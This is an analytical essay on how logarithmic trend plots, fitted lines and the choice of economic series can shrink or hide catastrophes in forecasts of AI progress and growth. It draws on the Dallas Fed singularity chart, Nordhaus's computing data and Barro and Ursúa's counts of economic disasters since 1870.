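# How smooth long-run trend plots hide catastrophes in AI progress forecasting

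## Trend plots and the claim that they hide catastrophes

Forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects often start with trend extrapolation. A forecaster plots a quantity against time, such as income per person or the difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can complete, fits a curve to the data and extends it into the future. For long periods, forecasters often use a logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. Critics object that such plots make the past look calmer than it was, and that a method that smooths over wars and depressions could also smooth over a catastrophe caused by AI.

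A chart from June 2025 can be used to support both sides. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas plotted US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and extended it to 2050 with four lines. They wrote that growth had averaged about 1.9% a year "despite two world wars, the Great Depression", the slump of 2007–09 and a run of technologies that people once thought at least as important as AI seems now. The first line continues that trend. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which raises GDP per person by a few thousand dollars by 2050. The other two illustrate a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy changes fast and unpredictably. One of them rises steeply as scarcity ends, and the other represents human extinction.

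Wynne and Derr saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme line, and called the small boost more reasonable. Even that boost is at the bottom of a range from Goldman Sachs economists that runs up to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.5. Yet the extreme lines made the chart famous. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic shared it and the Financial Times cited it. Fortune (2026) reported that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank was still using its outcomes in July 2026, in a warning about AI investment and debt. Some readers thought the chart should not have included the extreme lines at all. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey complained that they were not based on any model and that the steady trend was what mattered.

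This chart counts against the claim that trend plots hide catastrophes, because it shows extinction. But it shows nothing between extinction and mild prosperity. No line falls by a tenth or a third and then recovers, although the historical part of the chart includes the Great Depression. Reid noticed one such gap. Moneywise quotes him on a future in which AI proves "a damp squib" and the investment bubble bursts or slowly deflates. The extinction line is also odd to plot on this axis, because GDP per person is undefined when nobody is alive.

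### The terms, and one example

On a logarithmic scale, which economists also call a ratio scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. The Stanford growth economist Charles Jones uses one to plot US income per person in his lecture slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The axis has evenly spaced marks at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 dollars. The lowest step adds 4,000 dollars and the highest adds 32,000, but all the steps are the same height because each is a doubling.

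An exponential trend grows by the same percentage every year. A quantity that starts at y₀ and grows at rate g reaches y₀(1 + g)^t after t years. Its logarithm is log y₀ + t·log(1 + g), so the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with a slope that depends only on g. The axis has no zero because repeatedly halving a positive number never produces zero.

An economy with an income of 100 that grows 2% a year doubles to 200 in 35 years. If a crisis instead cuts income from 100 to 80 at the start, the drawdown, meaning the fall below the highest earlier value, is 20%. The long-run effect depends on the growth that follows. If the economy grows faster than 2% until it is back on its old path, it still reaches 200 in year 35, after some years of lower income than it would have had without the crisis.

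If growth only returns to 2%, income passes its old peak after about eleven years, which ends the drawdown. But in year 35 income is 160, still 20% below the old path. Economists call this a level shift. On a logarithmic plot, the new line runs parallel to the old one but lower. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate itself. If growth is 1% instead of 2%, with no crisis, income in year 35 is 142, which is 29% below the old path, and the gap keeps widening. This outcome leaves people poorest in year 35, even though it involves no drawdown.

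### The smooth line as an argument

A straight line on such a plot describes the past, but people can also use it to argue about what AI will do. In the essay that shares its title with the slides, published in the summer of 2026, Jones observed that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate. Perhaps the economy needed every one of them to maintain that rate, and AI is the next idea that will help maintain it.

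Jones does not rely on that reading. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up, and the same essay argues that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may hasten its dangers. Still, those dangers appear in his text and not in his chart. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) called another stretch of 2% growth the "worst case scenario", meaning the worst case for growth. Later in the talk he discussed the chance that AI kills everyone, at length and with evident worry, but as a separate subject. He also said that the internet changed the world profoundly and that "you don't really see it" in the 2% chart. A smooth line on that chart is therefore poor evidence that nothing large happened.

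In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the smooth curve to reassure readers. He wrote that technological progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". An exponential on an ordinary axis does look like that from every point along it. Altman also expected that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable", and he closed with the wish that humanity "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". But the curve tracks technological progress, and its smoothness doesn't show that people's lives will go smoothly. Altman acknowledged dangers, including the loss of whole classes of jobs, an unsolved alignment problem, and the harm that a small misalignment could do across hundreds of millions of users, but none of these would bend the curve.

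The line also looks straight partly because of where the measurement starts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compared 150 years of constant growth per person in the leading economies with 10,000 years of world output, whose growth has accelerated significantly. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, pointed out that US growth since the 1950s has come partly from increases in education and in the rate of investment in ideas, neither of which can continue forever.

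### Four ways to lose a catastrophe

In a mild form, the case against trend plots is hardly controversial. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists as a limitation that extrapolation "assumes continuity" and cannot predict discontinuities. Its two examples are breakthroughs and plateaus, and it does not mention disasters there. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) extends the criticism to accounts of AI risk. It argues that stories in which humanity gradually loses control also assume uninterrupted technological progress, and it calls leaving out society an unrealistic simplification.

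The stronger claim is that smooth plots routinely hide catastrophes. Testing it first requires defining "hide", because a plot can fail to show a catastrophe in four different ways.

1. The display makes the fall small. The data contain the fall and so does the plot, but the axis gives it little room. Four doublings lie between the lowest and highest marks on Jones's axis, so the drop from 100 to 80 in the example would take up about 8% of that height.

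2. The series never records the harm. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, modelled an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations. GDP growth rises to 15% a year. A plot of GDP alone would show a boom. A frontier series, which records only the best result so far, cannot fall at all: the airspeed record stays where it is when an aircraft crashes.

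3. The fit averages the fall away. Growth of 1.9% a year over the 154 years of the Dallas Fed chart multiplies income about eighteenfold. Anyone who computes that average from the first and last values has used two numbers, and would get the same answer with or without a depression in between. A regression through every year does take the depression in, as scatter around the line, but a forecaster who then extends only the line leaves the scatter behind.

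4. The data come only from survivors. The American series describes a country that kept its institutions, and went on compiling statistics, throughout. Places that fell apart tend to have patchier records. Extinction is the limiting case, since nobody could compile a series that includes it. Every historical chart would lack it whether the risk had been tiny or large.

These problems need different remedies. Plotting the same numbers another way can fix the display, and adding a second series can show harms that the first leaves out. Reporting the spread around the trend line restores the scatter that the line omits. But no analysis of the surviving data can recover the cases that dropped out, so disputes about survivorship are much harder to settle than disputes about axes.

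Single examples of all four are easy to find, but they would not show that the hiding is systematic. For it to be systematic, large falls would have to be common enough for their absence to matter. In the economic record they are, since many countries have had at least one since 1870. The falls would also have to do lasting damage, because a fall followed by a full recovery barely affects a forecast for 2050. Finally, readers would have to underestimate the danger when they see a logarithmic plot, compared with seeing the same data drawn another way.

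The strong claim also requires trend plots to hide bad events more than good ones. If a plot flattens the effect of the internet as much as that of the Depression, it has no special bias toward good news. The most direct test would be to compare forecasters who have the same information and see whether those who rely on trend lines give lower odds of catastrophe than those who don't. If the heaviest users of trend lines turned out to be among the most worried, that would count against the strong claim.

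### The case for extrapolating

Defenders of trend plots can argue that a long-run growth rate is meant to estimate averages, such as roughly how rich people will be in 2050 if the coming decades resemble the past fifteen. That rate already includes the effects of past wars and slumps. Someone who wants to know about the worst year needs a different statistic. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes this distinction when it describes AI as "governable in its median effects, but potentially singular in its tail risks", where the tail is the set of outcomes far worse than the typical one. Average growth is still following the old trend so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve Board economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that the effects of AI on aggregate productivity growth were still small.

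Defenders can also point to extrapolation's track record. Sarma and colleagues say it has worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields, as with Moore's law for computer chips, and that AI performance has consistently followed its scaling laws as computing power grew by orders of magnitude. People who expected slower progress have predicted poorly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 forecasting contest in which forecasters thought it very unlikely that the score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, would be as high as the eventual 50.3%. Forecasters were too low again in the contest for 2023, and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

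The blogger Scott Alexander makes a version of the defence in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens. Alexander grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but argues that people keep predicting the flattening too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected solar installation to level off, but it kept growing at the same rate.

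Alexander's list of misjudged bends starts with a paper about AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gives the logarithmic axis as the main reason METR's graph is remarkable, since a straight line there means a fixed doubling time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to the same data and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. According to Alexander, the next model released departed from their curve.

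That verdict is a little harsh. Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their curve fit the existing points far better, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But it had an extra parameter, and they measured the errors in the raw horizon, where a few recent models with long horizons dominate the total. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for an early model as for a late one.

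Alexander chose cases in which bets against a trend failed, so they don't show how often such bets fail. He also discusses the airspeed record, which did flatten, at about 3,500 km/h. A larger problem is that the dispute is only about whether a curve keeps rising or levels off. In both cases the curve never falls, and it doesn't measure harm. Alexander can be entirely right about AI capabilities without answering what a capability plot leaves out. He defends the trend because he thinks it may reach a "scary level", and he uses extrapolation to make the danger visible.

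Alexander proposes a rule of thumb called Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. It predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has run for t years, the chance that it survives another s years is t/(t + s). After seven years of rapid AI scaling, the formula gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two more, though Alexander admits he doesn't know what the distribution behind the formula means for AI. Applied to the 154 years of the Dallas Fed line, the formula gives about a 14% chance that the trend changes by 2050, but it doesn't give the odds that the change would be an acceleration rather than a collapse.

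## How the axis, the fitted line and the choice of series shrink a fall

The same fall can look like a cliff on one plot and a dent on another, and a little arithmetic gives its size on each. Suppose a quantity drops by a fraction d, from y to (1 − d)y. On a logarithmic axis, height follows the logarithm, so the drop covers ln y − ln((1 − d)y), which simplifies to −ln(1 − d). The whole axis covers ln R, where R is the value at the top divided by the value at the bottom. The fall therefore takes up this share of the plot's height:

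−ln(1 − d) / ln R

On a linear axis that runs from zero to a top value T, the drop covers d × y out of T, so its share is:

d × y / T

On a logarithmic axis, a 20% fall has the same height whether the country was rich or poor when it began. On a linear axis, the height depends on the amount lost, so a 20% fall takes up more of the plot if the country was richer.

### The Great Depression on two axes

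US GDP per person fell 29% in the Depression, from $9,111 in 1929 to $6,508 in 1933 in 2012 prices, according to official figures tabulated in a blog post, *Per Capita Real GDP in The U.S., 1929-2020* (The Dangerous Economist, 2021). *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) plots a longer series, in which income rises nearly 17-fold between 1870 and 2014. On a logarithmic axis with exactly that range, the fall takes up about 12% of the height (0.336/2.83 in natural logs). Jones's axis runs from $2,000 to $64,000, a 32-fold range, which reduces the share to just under 10%. On a linear axis that ends at the 2014 level of $53,132, the share is 5%.

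So the logarithmic axis, which critics blame for hiding disasters, shows this one at more than twice the size that the linear axis does. The table below applies both formulas to four falls, the last of them hypothetical, using the 17-fold logarithmic axis and the linear axis that ends in 2014.

| Fall in US GDP per person | Size | Dollars lost | Share of logarithmic axis | Share of linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
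| 1929–33 | 29% | 2,603 | 12% | 5% |
| 1944–47 | 17% | 2,873 | 7% | 5% |
| 2007–09 | 4% | 2,297 | 2% | 4% |
| A Depression-sized fall from the 2014 level | 29% | 15,180 | 12% | 29% |

The linear axis badly distorts the relative sizes of past falls. The slump of 2007–09 looks almost as deep as the Depression, and the fall after 1944, when war production ended, looks slightly deeper than the Depression. Someone who switched to a linear axis to make past disasters visible could easily conclude that the fall in the early 1930s was not unusually deep.

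A fall looks the same size on linear and logarithmic axes when y/T equals −ln(1 − d)/(d × ln R), where y is the level before the fall, T is the top value, d is the fraction lost and R is the ratio of the top value to the bottom one. For a 29% fall and a 17-fold range, that level is 42% of the top value, which US income passed in 1966. A fall of this size looks larger on the logarithmic axis before 1966 and larger on the linear axis afterwards. The crossover rises with the size of the fall, from about 35% of the top value for a very small fall to 49% for a halving.

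Forecasters care about falls that haven't happened yet, which would start near the top of the chart. A new Depression there would take up 29% of the height of a linear axis but only 12% of a logarithmic one, so critics of logarithmic plots have a good point. But the linear axis can lose this advantage when the chart also has to include a boom, as Wynne and Derr's does. If one scenario takes income to ten times the 2014 level, the linear axis must stretch tenfold, and the new Depression shrinks to 3% of its height. On a logarithmic axis stretched to the same level, it still takes up between 6% and 7%.

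Jones wrote that many recessions other than the Depression "barely make an impression on the eye" in his plot, because growth swamps fluctuations over long periods. He said the Depression did stand out, mostly for how anomalous it was, but he gave its size as nearly 20%, when the official figures put it at 29%. A reader who relied on his figure would think the worst fall on the chart was about two-thirds of its true size, though this one error doesn't show that the plot misled Jones.

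Making the horizontal axis logarithmic as well can hide more. *When logarithmic scales hide information* examines a popular COVID-19 chart that plotted each country's new weekly cases against its total cases, with both axes logarithmic. If total cases grow eightfold each week in one country and fourfold in another, the week's new cases make up 87.5% of the total in the first and 75% in the second. The two lines are therefore parallel and only 0.067 of a power of ten apart, even though the first outbreak multiplies 4,096-fold in four weeks and the second takes six. If the horizontal axis showed time, the lines would have clearly different slopes. Charts of an AI model's error against its computing power usually have two logarithmic axes too, and they also don't show how quickly either quantity changes over time.

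### A line that cannot reach zero

On a logarithmic axis, a fall of fraction d moves the line down by −ln(1 − d), which grows without limit as d approaches 1, so the axis can't show zero. From the 2014 level, the line leaves the bottom of the 17-fold axis once income has fallen by 94%. Any worse outcome looks the same, because the line stops at the edge of the plot. Extending the axis down to an income of one dollar at the same scale would make it almost four times as tall, and it still couldn't show extinction. Moneywise wrote that the extinction line on the Dallas Fed chart "collapses to zero", but a line can reach zero only on a linear axis.

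The lack of a zero on a logarithmic axis also causes trouble when forecasters combine scenarios. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance that income stays exactly on trend. The median forecast is the trend line, with no sign of the extinction risk. The ordinary average, counting extinction as zero income, is 5% below the trend, a shift of about 2% of the height of the 17-fold axis. The average of the logarithms is undefined because zero has no logarithm. A forecaster who works only in logarithms therefore has to exclude extinction before calculating anything and remember to report it separately.

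### What a fitted line does with a permanent loss

Suppose an economy grows 2% a year for 150 years, except that one disaster cuts its income by 10%. Assume the loss is permanent, as some real losses are. In logarithms, it is a step down of 0.105. Spread over 150 years, that lowers average growth by 0.07 percentage points a year, from 2% to 1.93%.

R-squared, the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, barely changes either. Without the disaster, a straight line fits the logarithms perfectly and R-squared is 1. With the disaster halfway through, it is 0.999, and no other timing brings it below 0.998. Even a permanent loss of 30% halfway through leaves it at 0.98. Almost all the variation comes from 150 years of growth, which multiplies income nearly twentyfold, and a permanent 10% loss is tiny by comparison. A high R-squared is therefore not evidence that the history was free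 of disasters.

When the disaster is recent, the fitted line also makes the forecast too high. If a disaster 20 years before the data end leaves final income at 90% of the old path, the line that best fits the whole series ends at about 95%. Anyone who extends that line is assuming, probably unintentionally, that the economy will recover half of its loss.

For the people who live through it, a permanent 10% loss of income is very expensive. Economists compare streams of income by their present value, which counts a future dollar for less than a dollar today. With income growing 2% a year and a discount rate of 4%, a permanent 10% loss that starts now has a present value of 0.10/(0.04 − 0.02), or five years of current income. At a discount rate of 3% it is ten years of income, and at 5% a little over three. If the economy instead recovered steadily over five years, the loss would be about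 a quarter of a year's income.

Someone who sees only the averages might treat the missing 0.07 points as slightly slower growth from now on. At the 4% discount rate, that would cost 1.7 years of income, a third of the true figure, because slower growth takes 150 years to do the damage that the disaster did at once.

The choice of start and end dates matters too. Jones calculated growth rates "peak to peak", for example from 1929 to 2007, so that the business cycle would not distort them. This is a sensible way to estimate a trend, but it requires a later peak, so it can only include falls that the economy has already recovered from.

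In Jones's data, a rise in the growth rate also mattered more for American incomes than the Depression did. Growth averaged 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Over the later 78 years, the extra 0.47 points raised income by 44%, more than enough to offset a 29% fall. On the plot, the change appears as a slight difference in slope, which Jones used a trend line to point out.

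### What GDP per person leaves out

A disaster can change both output and population, so GDP per person, which the arithmetic so far has relied on, may not fairly record what people lost. Between 1929 and 1933, total US GDP fell by 26%, according to *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a table in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. GDP per person fell further, by 29%, because the population kept growing.

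A plot of GDP per person can hide mass deaths. If a war or an epidemic kills a fifth of the population and total output also drops by a fifth, GDP per person doesn't change. If output drops by only 15%, perhaps because the farmland and factories survive, GDP per person rises by 6% and the plot shows a small boom. Plotting population next to total GDP would make the disaster obvious.

GDP also counts weapons and soldiers' pay, so war production can raise it while households consume less. In the Census Bureau's table of *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items*, US GDP per person rose by 80% from 1939 to 1944, but consumption per person rose by only 10%. Over the next three years, GDP per person fell by about a sixth while consumption per person rose by about a sixth. The fall of 1944–47 in the table above, which looks deeper than the Depression on a linear axis, was largely the end of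 war production. In Britain, GDP rose during both world wars while consumer spending fell sharply, according to NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870* (2008), which summarises research by the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa.

### Price weights and technological jumps

To calculate real GDP, which leaves out inflation, statisticians also have to decide which prices to use when they add up different goods. The simplest method is to value every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that this method can make a technological revolution almost invisible.

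In his example, an economy produces 3 units of apples and 3 units of brass, all at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and brass output rises to 15 units, while the price and output of apples stay the same. At the old prices, GDP triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, and it would rise even less if brass became cheaper still.

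Wentworth concluded that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He had thought the smooth history of GDP was fairly strong evidence that AI progress would also be smooth, but he now thought people could learn "basically-nothing" about AI progress from it. Even after a massive jump in AI, statisticians would add up output at the prices that followed the jump, so whatever AI had not made cheap would dominate the total.

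Replies to the post raised two main objections. The first was that most rich countries no longer use prices from one fixed year. The United States switched in 1996 to chaining, which compares each year with the next using prices from both, then links the comparisons. For the apples and brass, the American formula takes the geometric mean of 3 and 1.36, which is about 2. Wentworth had mentioned chaining in the post, but he thought the lesson still held for growth over long periods.

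The other objection was that GDP should give less weight to goods that become cheap. One commenter argued that, for small changes, a good's price reflects how much buyers value one more unit. If people badly want more of a good, its price holds up as output grows, and it keeps its weight in GDP. If they don't, it should lose weight. For example, nobody can make 2058 vintage wine today at any price, and one day it will cost very little, but that won't make the world of 2058 much richer.

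Wentworth answered that he wanted to know whether someone looking at the GDP curve could tell that a revolution had happened, and that he wasn't using GDP to measure welfare. He also narrowed the claim, at least to revolutions in which a good's price falls by more than its consumption rises.

Whether a jump in AI would show up clearly in GDP depends largely on whether people would end up spending more or less on the things it made cheap. In the example, the price of brass falls tenfold and output rises fivefold, so total spending on brass halves. If output had risen twentyfold, spending would have doubled, and GDP would have grown 2.7-fold even at the new prices. Wentworth assumed that people would spend less on the things AI made cheap, which could easily be wrong for some of them.

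The same numbers in reverse describe a disaster in which brass output falls from 15 units to 3 and the price rises from 10 cents to $1. GDP falls by 27% when measured at the prices before the collapse, and by 67% at the prices after it. A cheap good that everybody depends on can have very little weight in GDP until it runs short.

GDP can even move in the wrong direction. The commenter maximkazhenkov imagined a very cheap pill that gives people 30 more years of health. Its sales would add little to GDP, and it would wipe out much of the healthcare industry, so the statistics might show a recession. Another reader often met people who were sure that AI would raise GDP drastically before it killed everyone, and usually answered that GDP won't work "as a fire alarm".

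### Did the world wars leave a mark on computing?

The history of computing can be used to test whether a curve that looks smooth really is. The investor Steve Jurvetson regularly publishes a chart of the computing power a dollar buys, going back to mechanical calculators. In *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), he wrote that the Great Depression, the world wars and recessions "do not introduce a meaningful change" in the curve's long-term path. He granted that the revenues, profits and fates of the companies behind the data points might swing wildly. In *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), he went further and called this progress the reason economic growth exists.

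The chart's axis would make most interruptions hard to see. According to the caption of *The Moore's Law Update*, each mark on the vertical axis is 100 times the one below, and the chart covers a 10²¹-fold improvement. On this logarithmic axis, a Depression-sized fall would take up 0.7% of the chart's height, and a 90% fall less than 5%. If all progress had stopped for five years during a war and then resumed at its old rate, the line would afterwards be lower by about 4% of the chart's height. The chart also plots a frontier series, which can't fall.

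The economist William Nordhaus studied much the same history and came to a different conclusion. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he compared the speed and cost of 253 devices with calculation by hand and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. His best estimate of the year was 1944, although the data couldn't clearly separate it from the years on either side. Before the break, computing productivity grew about 3% a year, roughly as fast as productivity in the whole economy. The cost of a computation fell 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, so 64% means the cost roughly halved each year.

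Nordhaus had figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. But over 50 years, a threefold error at one end changes the growth rate by only about two percentage points a year, which is too little to explain the 34-point jump he found between his two trends.

The disagreement probably comes from which machines each man included and how he measured them. The logarithmic axis doesn't explain it, because a rise in growth from 3% a year to 37% would appear there as a sharp bend. Jurvetson may be right that the wars left no dip. But if Nordhaus's data are even roughly right, Jurvetson's broader claim fails, because the biggest change in the history of computing came during or just after a war. Nordhaus didn't claim that the war caused the change, but the US Army paid for ENIAC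 (1946), the first electronic automatic computer on his list of milestones.

This smooth-looking curve therefore hid an acceleration. Nordhaus estimated that growth averaged about 20% a year from 1850 to 2006, which is far too fast for the decades before the Second World War and too slow for nearly all of those after it. A forecaster in 1945 who extended the old 3% trend would have expected computing per dollar to improve about threefold by 1980. At the rate Nordhaus measured for those years, it improved about 400,000-fold.

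## How often economies have suffered disasters since 1870

Leaving large falls out of a forecast does little harm if they are rare. The fullest count comes from Barro and Ursúa (2008), whose research NBER summarised. They collected yearly figures for GDP per person in 36 countries and consumer spending per person in 24, all starting before 1914, and looked for every large fall between 1870 and 2006.

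### Counting from peak to trough

In this count, an economic disaster is a fall of at least 10% from peak to trough, however many years it takes. The peak is the last year before a series turns down, the trough is the lowest point that follows, and the fall is measured as a percentage of the peak. US GDP per person fell 29% from its peak in 1929 to its trough in 1933, so the Great Depression counts as one disaster lasting four years.

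Barro and Ursúa classified the years between a peak and its trough as disaster years and all others as normal years. A new disaster can begin only in a normal year, so they estimated the annual probability of one starting by dividing the number of disasters by the number of normal years. For GDP, 152 disasters in 4,123 normal years gives 3.7%. For consumption, 95 disasters in 2,620 normal years gives 3.6%. They rounded both to 3.5%. On average, GDP disasters were falls of 21% over 3.5 years, and consumption disasters were falls of 22% over 3.6 years. About 11% of all years in the GDP data, counted across countries, were disaster years.

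This method counts any fall of 10%, even one that only reverses a temporary boom, as the American fall of 1944–47 largely did. As a check, Barro and Ursúa repeated the count after smoothing each series to remove short dips. They found 70 GDP disasters, with an annual probability of 1.7% and an average fall of 22%. A forecaster who cares only about persistent losses should therefore use this lower rate, which is about half the unsmoothed one.

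Some countries have had much worse economic disasters than the American Depression. Between 1939 and 1944, French GDP per person fell by 41%. French consumption fell by 58%, compared with 21% for American consumption in the Depression. The largest GDP fall in the study was Germany's, which reached 74% in 1946. Studies of the United States usually treat the Depression as the worst case, and some researchers have estimated the odds of disaster from it alone.

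Barro and Ursúa plotted these histories on logarithmic axes with a 245-fold range. On such a plot, the Depression takes up 6% of the height and the German collapse takes up 24%, which is easily visible. Someone who has seen only the American chart doesn't know about the German collapse because the chart covers only the United States, not because its axis is logarithmic.

### From one year to twenty-five

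The forecasts on the Dallas Fed chart run for about 25 years. If the average record since 1870 is a fair guide, a country has a 3.5% chance each year of a disaster, meaning a fall of at least 10%. The chance of at least one in 25 years is then 59% (1 − 0.965²⁵).

The table applies the same calculation to some of Barro and Ursúa's other ways of counting GDP disasters. It uses their unrounded probabilities, so the first row is slightly above 59%. The OECD group consists of 21 mostly rich countries.

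| GDP disasters included | Number | Average fall | Chance per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 152 | 21% | 3.7% | 61% |
| OECD countries | 75 | 22% | 2.9% | 52% |
| Other countries | 77 | 19% | 5.1% | 73% |
| Countries not fighting a war | 112 | 17% | 2.6% | 48% |
| Falls of at least 20% | 54 | 34% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Falls of at least 40% | 14 | 53% | 0.3% | 7% |

The wars affected the size of disasters more than their number. Leaving out countries that were fighting removes 40 disasters, which averaged about 32%, but the chance of a disaster in 25 years is still close to a half. The fourth row doesn't describe a world at peace, because it includes neutral countries whose economies suffered from other countries' wars.

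The choice of period matters much more. After the Second World War, the OECD countries had only six GDP disasters, and the two largest were the American and British falls that followed the war. Six disasters in 21 countries over about 60 years gives each country a chance of roughly 0.5% a year, or 11% over 25 years. Countries outside the OECD had 24 disasters in the same period, so their chance over 25 years is still more than 40%.

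A forecaster for a rich country can defend either 11% or 52%, depending on whether a period like 1914 to 1947 could happen again. The period before 1914 suggests that 11% is too low. The same 21 countries had 19 GDP disasters between 1870 and 1913, about 2% per country per year, even though there was no world war. But early GDP figures are rougher than modern ones, and data errors can look like crises, so the true rate may have been lower.

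Barro and Ursúa assumed that the probability of disaster was the same in every country and every year. If it actually changes from one era to another, disasters cluster in the bad eras and more 25-year periods have none, so 59% is too high even if the long-run average of 3.5% a year is right. Suppose the disaster rate is 0.5% a year in calm eras and 10% in turbulent ones, and just under a third of eras are turbulent, which makes the average 3.5%. The chance of a disaster in 25 years is then 12% in a calm era and 93% in a turbulent one, or 37% for someone who doesn't know which is coming.

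They also treated each country as a separate piece of evidence, while acknowledging that wars, financial crises and epidemics cross borders. In their longer list of 39 countries, 74 of the 169 GDP disasters belong to the two world wars and the Depression. A count of 152 therefore makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because there have been only a few global catastrophes. Disasters also often hit many countries at once, so a country in trouble can't count on healthy neighbours to trade with or borrow from.

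### How fat the tails are

Economic growth is fat-tailed, meaning extreme years are more common than a bell curve with the same spread would predict. From 1948 to 2006, GDP per person in the OECD countries grew by an average of 2.9% a year, with a standard deviation of 2.8%. A forecaster who fitted a bell curve to those figures and treated the years as independent would estimate a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that GDP per person would be 10% lower after four years. Yet the same countries had about 50 disasters between 1914 and 1947.

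*On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin, 2011) measures the size of a disaster by the ratio of normal income to disaster income, z = 1/(1 − b), where b is the fraction lost. A 50% fall gives z = 2, and a 75% fall gives z = 4. The paper fits a power law in which the chance that a disaster exceeds z is proportional to z^(−α), so a smaller α means a fatter tail.

A single power law predicted too few large disasters, so Barro and Jin used one exponent for smaller disasters and another for larger ones. For consumption, the exponent was about 10 for falls of less than about 27.5% and about 4.2 for larger falls. With an exponent of 4.2, doubling z makes disasters of at least that size about 18 times rarer, so about one in 18 disasters that at least halve consumption cuts it by three-quarters or more.

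Only 22 consumption disasters were large enough to help estimate the power law's upper exponent, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 6.1. The frequency of disasters worse than any on record is therefore very uncertain. If the power law continues to hold, a fall of at least 90% should happen about once in 500,000 country-years, but the confidence interval allows anything from once in 25,000 to once in 25 million.

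The economist Robin Hanson concluded from an earlier draft of this work that economic downturns are not existential risks, meaning risks to the existence of civilisation or humanity. In the Overcoming Bias post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, he pointed out that wars, epidemics and earthquakes have such long tails that most of the expected harm comes from the largest events. For example, he expected most people who die in epidemics to die in ones that kill much of the population. Downturns would have that property only if α, as defined above, were 1 or less. The estimate is about 4, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1.

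That seems right for recessions and financial crises, but it is much less reassuring about catastrophes in general. Many of the largest falls in the data happened in wars, whose death tolls do have long tails, and per-person averages leave out the dead. One of Hanson's readers suggested that the shocks to watch for probably come from outside the economy. The same reader thought the 1918 influenza had left little economic trace, which might mean that economies are very resilient. Barro and Ursúa suspected that the influenza had contributed to the falls of 1920–21, though its effects are hard to separate from those of the First World War because the two came so close together.

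Barro and Jin warned against reading too much into the absence of extremely large disasters from their data. They considered a hypothetical, separate class of "super disasters" with a much fatter tail and a probability of 0.01% a year. A sample of 5,000 country-years, slightly more than their whole GDP record, would have a 61% chance of containing none. They also noted that figures tend to be missing for the largest disasters, sometimes because the government has collapsed.

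Fat tails also appear in much milder downturns. *Disasters Everywhere* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2020) studies advanced economies since 1870 and argues that ordinary peacetime recessions resemble "mini-disasters", because growth falls more sharply than it rises. The paper first made this claim about all business cycles, but the published version limits it to "many if not most" of them.

Barro and Ursúa found less of a tilt towards bad years than they had expected. GDP growth leaned towards large falls in 24 of 32 countries, but consumption growth did so in only 11 of 21. In a later survey, *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011), they explained that the extreme good years were mostly recoveries from disasters. A smooth trend line may leave out about as many extreme good years as bad ones, but many of those good years only made up for earlier losses.

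### A smooth line from an unusual country

The United States has had five GDP disasters since 1870, slightly more than the average of about four, and 16 of the 35 countries that Barro and Ursúa compared had steadier yearly GDP growth. But American consumption has had only two disasters, and Britain is the only country in their table whose consumption growth was steadier.

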